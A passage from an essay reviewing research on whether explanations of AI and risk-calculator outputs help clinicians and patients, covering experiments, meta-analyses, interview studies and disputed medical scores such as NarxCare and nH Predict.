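Sonographers normally work out the age of a fetus by measuring it on an ultrasound scan. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to judge the age by eye from pictures of the head, which they are not trained to do. Each participant judged 65 pictures per round in three rounds, at least a day apart. They had no help in the first round, saw a model's estimate in the second, and in the third also saw which parts of the picture the model had matched with parts of its training pictures.

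The model's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanations brought it down to 14.3, a change small enough to be chance. On its own, the model was wrong by only 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying it. They gave it a weight of 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them. By the formula above it deserved roughly 0.76. (This is a rough figure, because people and models probably find the same pictures difficult.)

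Nicolson and colleagues also propose judging reliance case by case. They count it as appropriate if a person moves towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own initial estimate, or doesn't move towards it when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 66% of pictures without explanations and 69% with them, a difference that could again be due to chance. In round three, people ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one, so a clinic that worries only about overreliance would miss the more common error.

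The participants reacted very differently to the same explanations. Six became more accurate and four became less accurate. The participant who improved most, by 7.1 days, went from 49% agreement with the model to 98%. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their accuracy worsened by 4.4 days. They wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The participant whose accuracy fell most, by 4.6 days, had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion. Another participant felt that if a model has proved accurate, "this is as much explanation as I need", which is close to London's view.

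Some of this variation must be noise. People's errors varied a lot in size from picture to picture, so with 65 pictures, a change of two or three days in one person's average means little. The larger changes are harder to explain as noise. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI didn't predict who would benefit, though with ten people only a very strong pattern would have been visible. So a hospital that knows the average effect of an explanation still doesn't know how it will affect the woman's doctor.

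The participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But as a group, participants became slightly more confident in round three without becoming clearly more accurate, and their trust in the model, if anything, fell. Because the explanations always came last, practice may account for some of the changes.

### Advice with and without reasons

Earlier work found even less effect. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer. Some cases came with no help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with that recommendation and a display of the inputs that had influenced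 it most.

Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation chose fluid doses that differed by 90 ml an hour on average from those chosen by doctors who had no help. With an explanation added, the difference was 85 ml an hour. The explanation had no effect for the blood pressure drug either. Doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with an explanation and 79 on one without, so they can't have studied the explanation for long.

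The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Several commented that the inputs listed in the explanations didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues consider it paradoxical that a model may be valuable because it finds patterns doctors miss, yet doctors are unlikely to find those patterns convincing as reasons. The woman's doctor would readily accept "high blood pressure" as a reason but might reject an unfamiliar input that is equally predictive.

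These results don't necessarily contradict the blood experiment. The intensive care doctors may already have given the recommendation as much weight as they ever would, or the display may have been too crude to persuade them. These cases also have no accepted right dose, so the experiment could measure how much the AI changed the doctors' doses but not whether the changes were improvements.

Family doctors have taken part in experiments with a real risk score, QCancer. In one that Rago and colleagues describe, British GPs who saw a patient's score changed their inclination to refer the patient 26% of the time, but completely reversed their decision only 3% of the time. They were reluctant to trust the algorithm or adopt its advice. They were closer to the position of the woman's doctor than anyone in the scan experiments was, but the experiment tested how the score affected their decisions,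 not what reasons for it would have added.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three kinds of supporting information for an AI's advice, including two that a doctor could see in place of a list of stated factors. Average agreement with the advice was 0.76 when participants saw similar examples, 0.69 when they saw how well the AI performs, and 0.63 when they saw how much each feature had contributed. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. Still, showing the model's record seems able to produce at least as much agreement as showing its stated factors, and the record is also a reason to believe the advice.

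In the same experiment, agreement with the Centor score, a simple rule for judging sore throats, was only 0.42. Anyone can apply the rule by hand, but its readability didn't make it persuasive. The Centor score may have given different advice from the AI, so readability may not have been the only difference between them.

### When the advice is wrong

Supporters of explanations often say that they will protect doctors from bad advice, because a doctor will see when the reasons make no sense. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in a hospital's simulation suite. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, and a mannequin served as the patient. The physicians received invented recommendations, some deliberately dangerous, each shown beside four kinds of explanation.

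Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, on average 962 times per scenario compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation got 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The physicians' final doses of the blood pressure drug were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, so they weren't simply obeying the AI. But they don't seem to have used the explanations to find out what was wrong with the unsafe advice.

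The doctors may have been right not to. The researchers acknowledge that they used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the explanations could not help a doctor tell which version they were facing. Although the experiment fairly tests where doctors look when they are suspicious, it is poor evidence on whether a good explanation could have warned them.

In a much larger randomised study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models that had been deliberately biased, for example towards predicting pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could in principle have given them a clue to the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray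 with little bearing on the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The changes from that level, in percentage points, were:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm by about 2 points, with an uncertainty range from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. They may have helped a little, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians with no AI. This is the best evidence that showing doctors which parts of an image influenced a model won't protect patients from a biased one. But the evidence concerns images, and the woman's doctor might find it easier to notice an odd factor in a list of four than an odd patch of colour on an X-ray.

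Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of a model's predictions from medical images. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

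One negative result comes from *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, in which ten clinicians judged whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians went along with the model's predictions 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases the model got wrong. In another study, 28 clinicians became less accurate at reading breast scans as the explanations became more detailed.

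Both positive results came from designs meant to make people think harder. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis instead of a single prediction with its supporting reasons. This is sensible because it gives doctors both sides to compare, but ten people are far too few to show that it works in general.

### Pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people were right on classification tasks, such as choosing between two answers.

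Haag reports effects in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 better than people with no help, which puts the average person with help ahead of about 70% of those without it. Most of this benefit came from the advice itself, since people who had explanations did only 0.09 better than people who had the same kind of advice without them (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). This puts the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of those who had only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference.

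Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. The estimate was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

Little of this evidence seems to be medical. The tasks included predicting incomes, reoffending and loan repayment, judging the sentiment of beer reviews, and estimating the fat in a meal. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learn in one can carry over to the next. The blood, ultrasound and intensive care experiments would have been excluded for this reason. The pooled figure is a good guide to what explanations do for people in general, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding about doctors.

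Some of the better experiments with clinicians, which Haag didn't pool, found much the same thing, which makes Haag's result more relevant. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

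The two reviews reach different conclusions about whether the kind of explanation matters. Ud Din and colleagues think that similar cases, counterfactuals and medical concepts show more promise than heat maps and SHAP values. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions (0.11), examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02). Haag's comparison seems more reliable, because Ud Din and colleagues couldn't pool their studies, and their strongest evidence for counterfactuals is an experiment on 118 people who weren't medical experts. But Haag's averages include beer reviews and loans, so they could easily hide a difference that matters when reading a scan. Neither review settles whether a clinic should use a list of factors or a set of similar patients.

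### What researchers measure

The review by Ud Din and colleagues also shows what researchers choose to find out. They sorted the explicit measurements in the 51 imaging studies into six kinds:

| What the study measured | Studies | Found a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
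| Which explanation clinicians prefer | 18 | 14 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 |

Explanations do best on usefulness, which researchers mostly measure by asking clinicians for ratings, and worst on safety, which they measure by showing clinicians wrong predictions. Counting higher trust as a positive effect is also questionable, because trusting a poor model more leaves both the doctor and the patient worse off.

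Even understanding is often self-reported. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists that Ud Din and colleagues rate as one of the more dependable, the doctors often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. Patients and lay people make the same mistake. Haas and colleagues found that German clinicians strongly supported SHAP charts for understanding a heart failure model, yet one of them said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Most found the chart intuitive after a brief explanation. Another clinician was pleased that the chart ranked NT-proBNP first, as he or she would have guessed, but agreement with one's own beliefs is as weak a test of a model for doctors as it is for patients.

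The samples are also small. The median imaging study had ten evaluators, and 31 of the 51 studies had a high risk of bias by the reviewers' standard, which counts any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk. Outside imaging, Algeffari and colleagues asked five clinicians from one institution to rate the SHAP explanations of their diabetes model. The average ratings on seven questions were between 3.6 and 4.6 out of 5. The researchers rightly say that this is no evidence of clinical benefit, but people citing the study could easily repeat that "clinicians found the explanations helpful" without mentioning that there were only five.

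Only four of the 51 studies took place in clinics with real or nearly real patients, and their results differ. In one, 45 emergency physicians reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 saw an accurate model's predictions with heat maps and didn't change their diagnoses. In another, at three hospitals, diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries improved significantly. Ud Din and colleagues found almost nothing on whether explanations improve patients' health. They also found no study that followed clinicians over time, so it's unclear whether doctors learn to use the stated factors well or stop reading them.

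Their six kinds of measurement don't include explaining a result to a patient, and neither do the measures in Haag's analysis or in the blood, ultrasound and intensive care experiments. This is a serious gap for anyone who defends explanations on the grounds that patients are entitled to reasons. A doctor can make an excellent decision with a SHAP chart and then wrongly tell the patient that her diuretic is responsible for half of her risk, while another who ignores the chart may explain the score well.

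A direct test wouldn't be especially hard to run. Researchers could give doctors the risk scores of patients who had agreed to take part, some with the model's record of accuracy, some with the stated factors and some with both. They would also plant an error in a few of the files. Each doctor would then explain the score in an ordinary consultation. Afterwards, the researchers could ask each patient what the percentage means and whether any drug on the list is harming her, and count how many of the planted errors the doctors and patients found. The patients might well find more than the doctors, since patients know which tablets they take.

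## Interviews, surveys and clinic studies of how patients receive risk scores

Many people have doubted a risk score that a calculator gave them, as the 58-year-old does. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed some of them, in a few cases after the score had changed the care a clinic offered. Most of the scores came from conventional calculators with a short list of inputs, so the doubts can't simply be a reaction to opaque models.

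### Remembering a risk and believing it

*Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* (Bayne, Fairey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which people received estimates of their own cancer risk. None recruited people because of a personal or family history of cancer. Most concerned breast cancer, and all but two took place in the United States.

Across three studies, 87% of people could repeat their risk estimate exactly just after receiving it. Two of the studies also asked people what they thought their risk really was. In the breast cancer study, only 17% of those who remembered the estimate gave a figure within half a percentage point of it, while 71% gave a higher one and 12% a lower one. In the colon cancer study, people's own figure matched the one they remembered 45% of the time and was higher 47% of the time. Bayne and colleagues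 conclude that fewer than half of people believe their estimate.

Another study found more agreement when it used a different question. Interviewers telephoned women some time later and asked how their actual risk compared with the estimate; 53% said it was "just the same" and 38% said it was greater. The stricter question in the breast cancer study may also exaggerate disbelief. The average ten-year risk in that study was under 3%, so a woman who heard 2.7% and answered "about 4%" would count as a disbeliever, even though she had understood that her risk was small.

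Most of the doubters thought their risk was higher than the estimate, whereas the 58-year-old thinks hers is lower. People tend to overestimate their risk of cancer before they see a calculated figure, and they then move only part of the way towards it. Bayne and colleagues describe a study of 62 female students, some of whom received only their own calculated risk. On average, those students put their chance of breast cancer at 48% beforehand and 27% afterwards. The calculated risks averaged about 11%, so the students moved a little more than halfway, which is a weight of advice of about 0.57 by the measure used in experiments with clinicians.

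The other students also read about two women whose situation was meant to look worse than their own. These students' average guess fell from 45% to 17%, a weight of about 0.8. Both weights are rough because they come from group averages. The descriptions of the two women gave no evidence that the calculator was right, but they seem to have made its figure easier to accept.

Bayne and colleagues compare this partial movement to Bayesian reasoning, in which a person combines new evidence with what she believed before. This can be sensible, since someone with good grounds for her earlier estimate shouldn't discard them because a calculator gives another figure. But a student who thinks she has an even chance of breast cancer probably has no such grounds, and moving halfway toward the calculator's figure doesn't make her new estimate reasonable.

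Of 13 trials that measured worry, anxiety or fear about cancer after people received a personal risk estimate, ten found no significant change and three found a reduction. This is reassuring for clinicians who worry that a personal risk will frighten people, but many of the participants had expected a higher figure than the one they received. A woman who feels well and is told her risk is 18% hears a higher figure than she expected, so she may react differently.

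### Feeling well and living healthily

One real patient reacted much like the invented one. Damman, Bogaerts and colleagues (2017), in *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, watched 16 Dutch people use an online calculator and then interviewed them. The calculator estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, type 2 diabetes or chronic kidney disease within seven years. A 58-year-old woman got 12%, labeled "slightly elevated". She said this meant nothing to her because she lived healthily, and added, "I'm never ill so I don't expect to be at risk."

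Damman and colleagues found that people mostly ignored the size of the number and judged their risk by what they already believed about causes and by whether they had any health complaints. Of the 16 participants, 14 could write down their percentage afterwards, though only five remembered the verbal label correctly. But many with risks between 12% and 23% thought these were low. A bar chart that ran up to 100% may have contributed, since even a serious risk appeared near the bottom. One woman had not misread her risk of 23%, but she put it down to stress, which wasn't one of the calculator's inputs.

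The participants had answered an advertisement about health websites, and 16 people are too few to show how common these reactions are. But they were looking at their own results, unlike nearly all the volunteers in the experiments on explanations.

### What women believe causes breast cancer

The best account of how such beliefs lead to doubt comes from breast screening. In the BC-Predict study, women in north-west England had a routine mammogram and then received a letter with their ten-year risk of breast cancer. The calculation used their age, family history, reproductive history and health habits, and, where available, their breast density and a genetic score. Woof, McWilliams and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 48 of these women in *Illness risk representations underlying women's breast cancer risk appraisals*.

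The researchers started from Cameron's theory that people judge their risk of a disease by comparing themselves with their own idea of what causes it. This comparison can go wrong even when a woman describes herself accurately. If she knows she is overweight but not that this makes breast cancer more likely, for example, she will leave her weight out of her estimate.

Most of the women attributed cancer risk to family history and unhealthy habits. Very few knew that reproductive history matters, apart from the effect of hormone replacement therapy. Olive exercised a lot, ate well and had no family history of cancer, so she expected a good result, but her letter put her at high risk (8% or more). She learned that this was because she had never had children and had gone through the menopause late. Hannah's letter put her at low risk (under 1.5%), but there was cancer in her family, and she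 wasn't sure she was convinced.

Olive's case is a good argument for telling patients the stated factors. She had expected a low risk because her understanding of the causes was incomplete, and the two factors, which she seems to have accepted, filled the gap. Hannah probably needed to hear instead that the calculation had already included her family history and her score was still low. A list of the factors that raised or lowered her score might have shown her this, but a list of only the most important ones might have left out family history, which would have confirmed her suspicion.

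Most of the women accepted their estimates. Some who didn't also did not see themselves as candidates for preventive drugs, so disbelief can affect treatment. But patients can refuse a drug for other reasons. Jennifer, who was at moderate risk, decided against one because her aunt had suffered bad side effects from what Jennifer thought was the same drug, so explaining her score again would hardly have changed her mind.

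### Conflicting advice

*Experiences of implementation of personalised risk estimates for breast cancer* (Fennell, Abukar and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven papers on risk estimates in clinical practice, three of them about women's own views. Forty of the 48 women in Woof and colleagues' analysis came from one of those three, so the review isn't independent support for that analysis. Hannah appears in both. But the review also includes interviews with women in Britain and France from MyPeBS, a trial of risk-based screening.

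Some of those women had reasons for doubt other than an incomplete picture of the causes. One received a high-risk result after a health professional had reassured her that the breast cancers in her family had appeared late in life. Another disregarded her result because relatives had developed breast cancer despite following the healthy habits her letter recommended. A third was told by her family doctor that her risk was very high, but the doctor couldn't explain why. She was upset and questioned whether to believe the result.

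That last case is the closest in these studies to the 58-year-old's conversation with her doctor. It concerns one woman, so it can't show how often an unexplained score leads to disbelief, but it shows that this can happen with a conventional calculator. The doctor's difficulty was presumably that nobody had told her what went into the score, since the method was not secret.

Fennell and colleagues found that women's belief in their results was associated with trust in whoever delivered them, especially if they already knew the person. One woman said that she would accept less frequent screening if the NHS was confident in recommending it. Women could also misunderstand results sent by letter. A woman at very high risk who got no follow-up call believed that she was going to have cancer within five years. She did not doubt the letter, and her doctor might never have found out about the misunderstanding,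 because patients who believe a score have less reason to ask about it.

### Factors the calculator left out

People who doubt a score often point to something the calculator didn't ask about. One man in the Dutch study thought it should have asked about exercise, diet and drug use instead of his height and waist measurement. Another participant took her result seriously but said she would value it more if it included many more factors.

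The clearest examples come from feedback on OPIS, a public website that estimates a couple's chance of a live birth over up to six cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Its model is based on the records of 113,873 women treated in Britain between 1999 and 2008. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) analysed 62 responses from patients and professionals over four years. Apart from problems with the display, the most common theme in patients' written comments was why the tool did not consider a particular feature, which the researchers call "feature why not considered".

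One patient had severe endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The website hadn't asked about it, so she assumed that her real chance was lower and that she shouldn't rely on the result. The developers had considered endometriosis and left it out because it didn't significantly improve the prediction, but they didn't explain this on the website. Another patient was having IVF because she was in a lesbian relationship. The website asked how long she had been trying to conceive, which made little sense for someone who had gone straight to IVF.

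Feature attribution can't resolve either woman's question. A patient who looks for endometriosis among the stated factors won't find it, and she can't tell from the list whether the developers tested it and found it unhelpful or never considered it. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation for patients must cover what the model leaves out. This seems right, and it needn't require new technology. A sentence about endometriosis on the website would have answered the first patient's question.

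### How high is high?

Even people who believe a number can disagree about what it means. Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues (2017), in *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, showed 27 people in Cambridge their own ten-year risks of common cancers. Almost all of them called the first figure low. When the researchers asked what would count as a high risk, the answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%. Seven people chose 10%, the most common answer, and four chose 20%. More than half couldn't really say why they had picked their number.

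This can be true despite the finding that people think their cancer risk is higher than the calculated one, if they distinguish the number from how it feels. For example, someone who had vaguely expected 20% may hear 2%, privately settle on 4%, and be very relieved.

One man did explain his answer. He thought 1% was high for an avoidable risk, since nobody would cross a road if one crossing in a hundred ended badly. His comparison works for a road with a safe crossing nearby, but avoiding a 1% cancer risk may take years of effort. As with the 58-year-old's tablets, the same number can reasonably be considered high in one case and low in another.

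When the figures appeared on a scale from green to red, the colour often mattered more than the number. One woman was so relieved to be in the green that she felt no need to look at the percentage. But two people disliked the colours, and one of them felt that the researchers were being manipulative and so doubted the risk itself. A clinic that prints 18% in red should expect some patients to respond to the colour rather than the number, and a few to distrust the score because of the colour.

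### What people say they want

Researchers have also asked people what they would want to know about an AI prediction. For *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth, along with eight health professionals and a small group of AI developers. The patients and professionals saw a mock-up of a tool that predicts postpartum depression, with results for an invented patient.

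The patients generally wanted to see all the factors behind the prediction, not only those someone could change. One said all the factors were helpful but she would change the wording. The model used labels from medical records, such as "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting in pregnancy), which many patients wouldn't recognise. Some factors, including marital status and body mass index, were sensitive. The professionals suggested showing what lowered the risk as well as what raised it.

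In BC-Predict, though, a woman at moderate risk saw little use in knowing that having children late had raised her score, because she couldn't do anything about it. Both attitudes are reasonable, since a factor that can't be changed is useless for lowering the risk but as relevant as any other for understanding or checking the score. The 58-year-old, for example, couldn't follow the arithmetic if age were left out.

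Most of the patients in Benda and colleagues' study wanted a professional to interpret the result, but they disagreed about when. Some preferred to see it online first so they could prepare, and others wanted somebody to sit down with them and go through it. Most of the professionals didn't feel qualified to do this, and they worried about finding the time.

Patients also wanted to know how accurate the model was, ideally for them individually. A clinic can't fully provide this because of the reference class problem, but it can report accuracy for people like them. Other patients were content to leave the judgement to professionals. One assumed that anything in her online record must be accurate for her. When patients trust the record this much, the clinic has the duty to check it.

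The threshold puzzled several people. The tool recommended a referral above 30%, and the fictional patient's risk was 32%. A nurse wouldn't necessarily know what to do with a result so close to the threshold, and one patient wondered about everybody in the middle of the range. One patient asked whether a high score could lead the authorities to take her child. To answer her, an explanation would need to cover who sees the score and what they may do with it, not just the factors behind it.

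The developers described a tension between accuracy and models that people can understand. This model is an odd example of that tension, because its best-performing early version was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the 58-year-old's. With 32 inputs it is longer than hers, but the main obstacles for patients were the labels and the lack of anyone to explain them.

*Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (2024) surveyed 500 American adults. About four in five said they valued being able to understand the individual factors behind their risk. A similar share said they would hold the health professional responsible if AI led to a wrong diagnosis.

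### Reasonable results without a rationale

Users of health apps can be much less interested in reasons. Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, interviewed 21 people aged 20 to 36 who had used apps such as Headspace and Apple Health. Several said they didn't need to know how an AI system reached a recommendation as long as it seemed reasonable. One said, "If the conclusion isn't outrageous and I think it's useful, I'll do it." Some made an argument that defenders of black-box AI also make, that people often can't explain their own hunches either.

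They did want to know which personal data the app had used, which is different from knowing how much each input contributed. Several would also trust an app more if a doctor or a regulator had endorsed it.

Their attitude makes sense for a suggestion to go to bed earlier, where a mistake does little harm and the user can see whether it helps. It works badly for a risk score, since the 58-year-old can't check the 18% by trying it for a week, and her sense that it is absurd is a poor test of whether it is right. These interviews were held in 2022 with young people talking mostly about wellbeing, and the same people might well ask for more if an app predicted that they were likely to end up in hospital.

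### When people have to choose

Asking people whether they would like an explanation doesn't show what they would give up to get one. Two earlier studies made people face that trade-off. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their results. They favoured accuracy for two medical tasks, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy for decisions in recruitment and criminal justice.

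This is fairly good evidence that informed members of the public would side with London in medical cases where the trade-off is real. But the jurors were choosing a system for everybody, before any of them had a result. Someone who votes for the most accurate system can still, without inconsistency, want to know why it put her risk at 18%.

In a conjoint survey, people choose repeatedly between packages of features, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 people in Denmark. Whether a physician kept final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, and whether the decision was explainable accounted for 27.3%. These weights depend on the options the researchers offered, so they don't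 show that responsibility generally matters 1.7 times as much as explanation. Still, they suggest that many patients may care more about who is responsible for a risk score than about how it was calculated.

### Why wishes and effects come apart

People's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Sivaprasad and colleagues surveyed 11 people with experience of IVF about the fertility tool. When they could write down any concern, only one mentioned the model's accuracy, and nobody questioned its reasoning. Given a list of questions to pick from, eight chose questions about its performance or data, and six chose its reasoning. The list may have given people words for a worry they already had, as Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest, or it may have created the worry. Either way, researchers who offer "I want to know how the AI reached its result" as an option will find more demand for explanations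 than those who wait for people to bring it up. Rossi and colleagues had similarly found that far more of their participants wrote about errors than about transparency.

People also don't always use the information they say they want. Participants in the Dutch study were curious about how others had scored and often compared themselves with people they knew. The screen showed the risk of someone their age with no risk factors, but eye-tracking data showed that they hardly looked at it. They may have wanted a comparison with friends or typical people their age instead, or the page may have been too crowded.

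Giving patients what they ask for may not change what they believe, either. One study that Bayne and colleagues reviewed tested the complaint that calculators ask too little almost directly. Researchers led some of the 72 students to believe that the calculation had used every factor they thought might be responsible for their own risk. Their estimates afterwards were no more accurate than those of the other groups. With so few students in several groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but its result is a reason not to assume that a longer questionnaire would persuade people.

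At least one feature that patients like also seems to help them. All 27 people in Cambridge liked being able to change their habits on the screen and watch the risk move. In a randomised trial of colon cancer estimates that Bayne and colleagues describe, people who could do this improved the accuracy of their beliefs more than people who couldn't. A clinic that offers this feature still has to prevent patients from treating every entry as something they should change, especially the diuretic.

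Patients' stated wishes still matter. An explanation that doesn't change a patient's belief may still let her find an error, or spare her the feeling that nobody will answer her. The patients Benda and colleagues interviewed were saying how they wanted a clinic to treat them, not predicting how a list of factors would change their accuracy. An experiment on accuracy can't show that they were wrong about how they wanted to be treated. But clinics shouldn't quote the same interviews as proof that explanations help patients judge whether a score is right.

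### Which doubts are evidence

A patient's doubt may be a sign that the score missed something, or it may be based on something the score already includes. The odds rule for working out how much a convincing explanation should count also applies to a new fact.

Take the fact that the 58-year-old feels well. Suppose that 90% of the people with her entries who stayed out of hospital had felt well at the time of the prediction, and so had 80% of those who later went in. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.89, and multiplying her odds of admission by it lowers her risk from 18% to about 16%. To bring it down to the 8% average, she would need a fact about 2.5 times as common among people who stayed out of hospital as among people who went in. Feeling well could only be that informative if no more than about 40% of the people who later went in had felt well. (These percentages are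 invented, but heart disease often develops for years without symptoms.)

A healthy life is weaker evidence than it seems, for a different reason. The Dutch calculator already used smoking, body mass index and waist measurement, so the 58-year-old's 12% already reflected much of what she meant by living healthily. Lowering the figure again for the same habits would count them twice. Her diet and exercise could still add some information, but only to the extent that they differ from those of other people with the same weight and waist. Hannah risked double counting in the other direction when she used her family history to question a score that already included it.

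Sivaprasad and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a risk calculator might leave out a fact about a patient. The developers may have tested the factor and found that it made no difference, or relied on earlier research that had found it unimportant. In both cases the patient has little reason to adjust her score. Her doubt is justified if the factor is known to matter but was too rare in the data for the model to use, or if its effect was unknown when the developers built the model. Even then, she may not know whether the score is too high or too low.

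The woman who went straight to IVF has a particularly strong objection. For most patients in the records, the time spent trying to conceive indicated how serious their infertility was. Her answer may have no connection to her fertility, but the model would treat it the same way. The patient with endometriosis has a weaker but still plausible objection. A factor that makes no significant difference across all patients with the disease could still matter at its most severe stage, which she has. "We tested it" is a better answer if the developers can also say how many patients like her they tested it on.

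Having relatives who fell ill despite healthy habits is poor evidence against a risk estimate, because such habits only make cancer less likely. But it may be good evidence of an inherited risk, which would be a reason to think the score is too low rather than to ignore it. If the 58-year-old mentioned that her mother had heart failure at 60, her doctor should take this seriously for the same reason. Suppose that, among people with the same entries as her, 30% of those who went into hospital had a parent with heart failure, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Her risk would then be about 31%, so she would have found a real gap in the model but been wrong to think it made her score too high.

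The professional who reassured the woman about late cancers in her family may have been right about that factor, and other factors may have raised her score. If so, the advice and the score don't contradict each other, and someone only needs to explain this to her. But if a professional has examined the patient or knows of a test result that the model didn't have, the disagreement is a good reason to reassess the patient's risk.

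When a doctor can't explain a score, nobody in the room can check whether the entries behind it are right, though the lack of an explanation isn't in itself evidence that the score is wrong. One health professional in Benda and colleagues' study warned that busy hospitals rarely keep charts up to date, so patients might wonder where a prediction came from. The patient's confusion may then be the only sign of a mistake. The 58-year-old's doctor can learn a lot by asking her, "What made you expect a lower number?" and then checking whether the reason she gives is in the model, in her record, or in neither.

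## Disputed scores and the legal right to an explanation

Suppose the 58-year-old asks what produced the 18%, and nobody at the clinic can or will tell her. Her doctor may not know, and the company that sells the software may keep the formula secret. Whether she has a legal right to an answer depends on where she lives, what the clinic does with the score, and whether a doctor or a computer makes the decision.

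### Three disputed medical scores

NarxCare is American software that reads a state's records of prescriptions for controlled drugs and gives each patient several scores from 000 to 999, including one for the risk of an overdose. In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* on a woman with endometriosis whose hospital stopped giving her opioids. Her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. She eventually worked out that the database listed drugs for her sick dogs under her name. The company said a score shouldn't replace a doctor's judgement.

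One woman's account can't show how often this happens, but it shows what a patient needs to catch such an error. "You've had strong drugs from several prescribers" might have been a faithful explanation of her score, but it would only have puzzled her. If she had seen a list of the actual prescriptions, she would have immediately recognised the dogs' tablets, which nobody at the hospital could have done for her.

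Since 2018, Britain has used a "transplant benefit score" to help decide who gets a donated liver. It estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, but counts only the next five years. Younger patients and their families have complained that the score keeps them waiting. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for 4.8 of those five years with a new liver and 3 without it, while a 60-year-old would live for 4.3 and 2. The older patient gets the higher score (2.3 against 1.8), although the younger one might gain another 40 years. The score could be accurate over five years, but the younger patient objects to the five-year limit itself, which a list of the personal factors behind her score wouldn't mention.

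In the third dispute, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, an American insurer, in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that doctors thought necessary, and that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions about coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

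Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have the strongest cases. But even an accurate estimate could lead to bad decisions. If half of similar patients need more than 17 days of care, an insurer that stops paying for all of them on day 17 cuts off half too early. The patient needs to hear why she in particular no longer needs care, which can't be determined from an average for other people.

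### A phone contract for €10 a month

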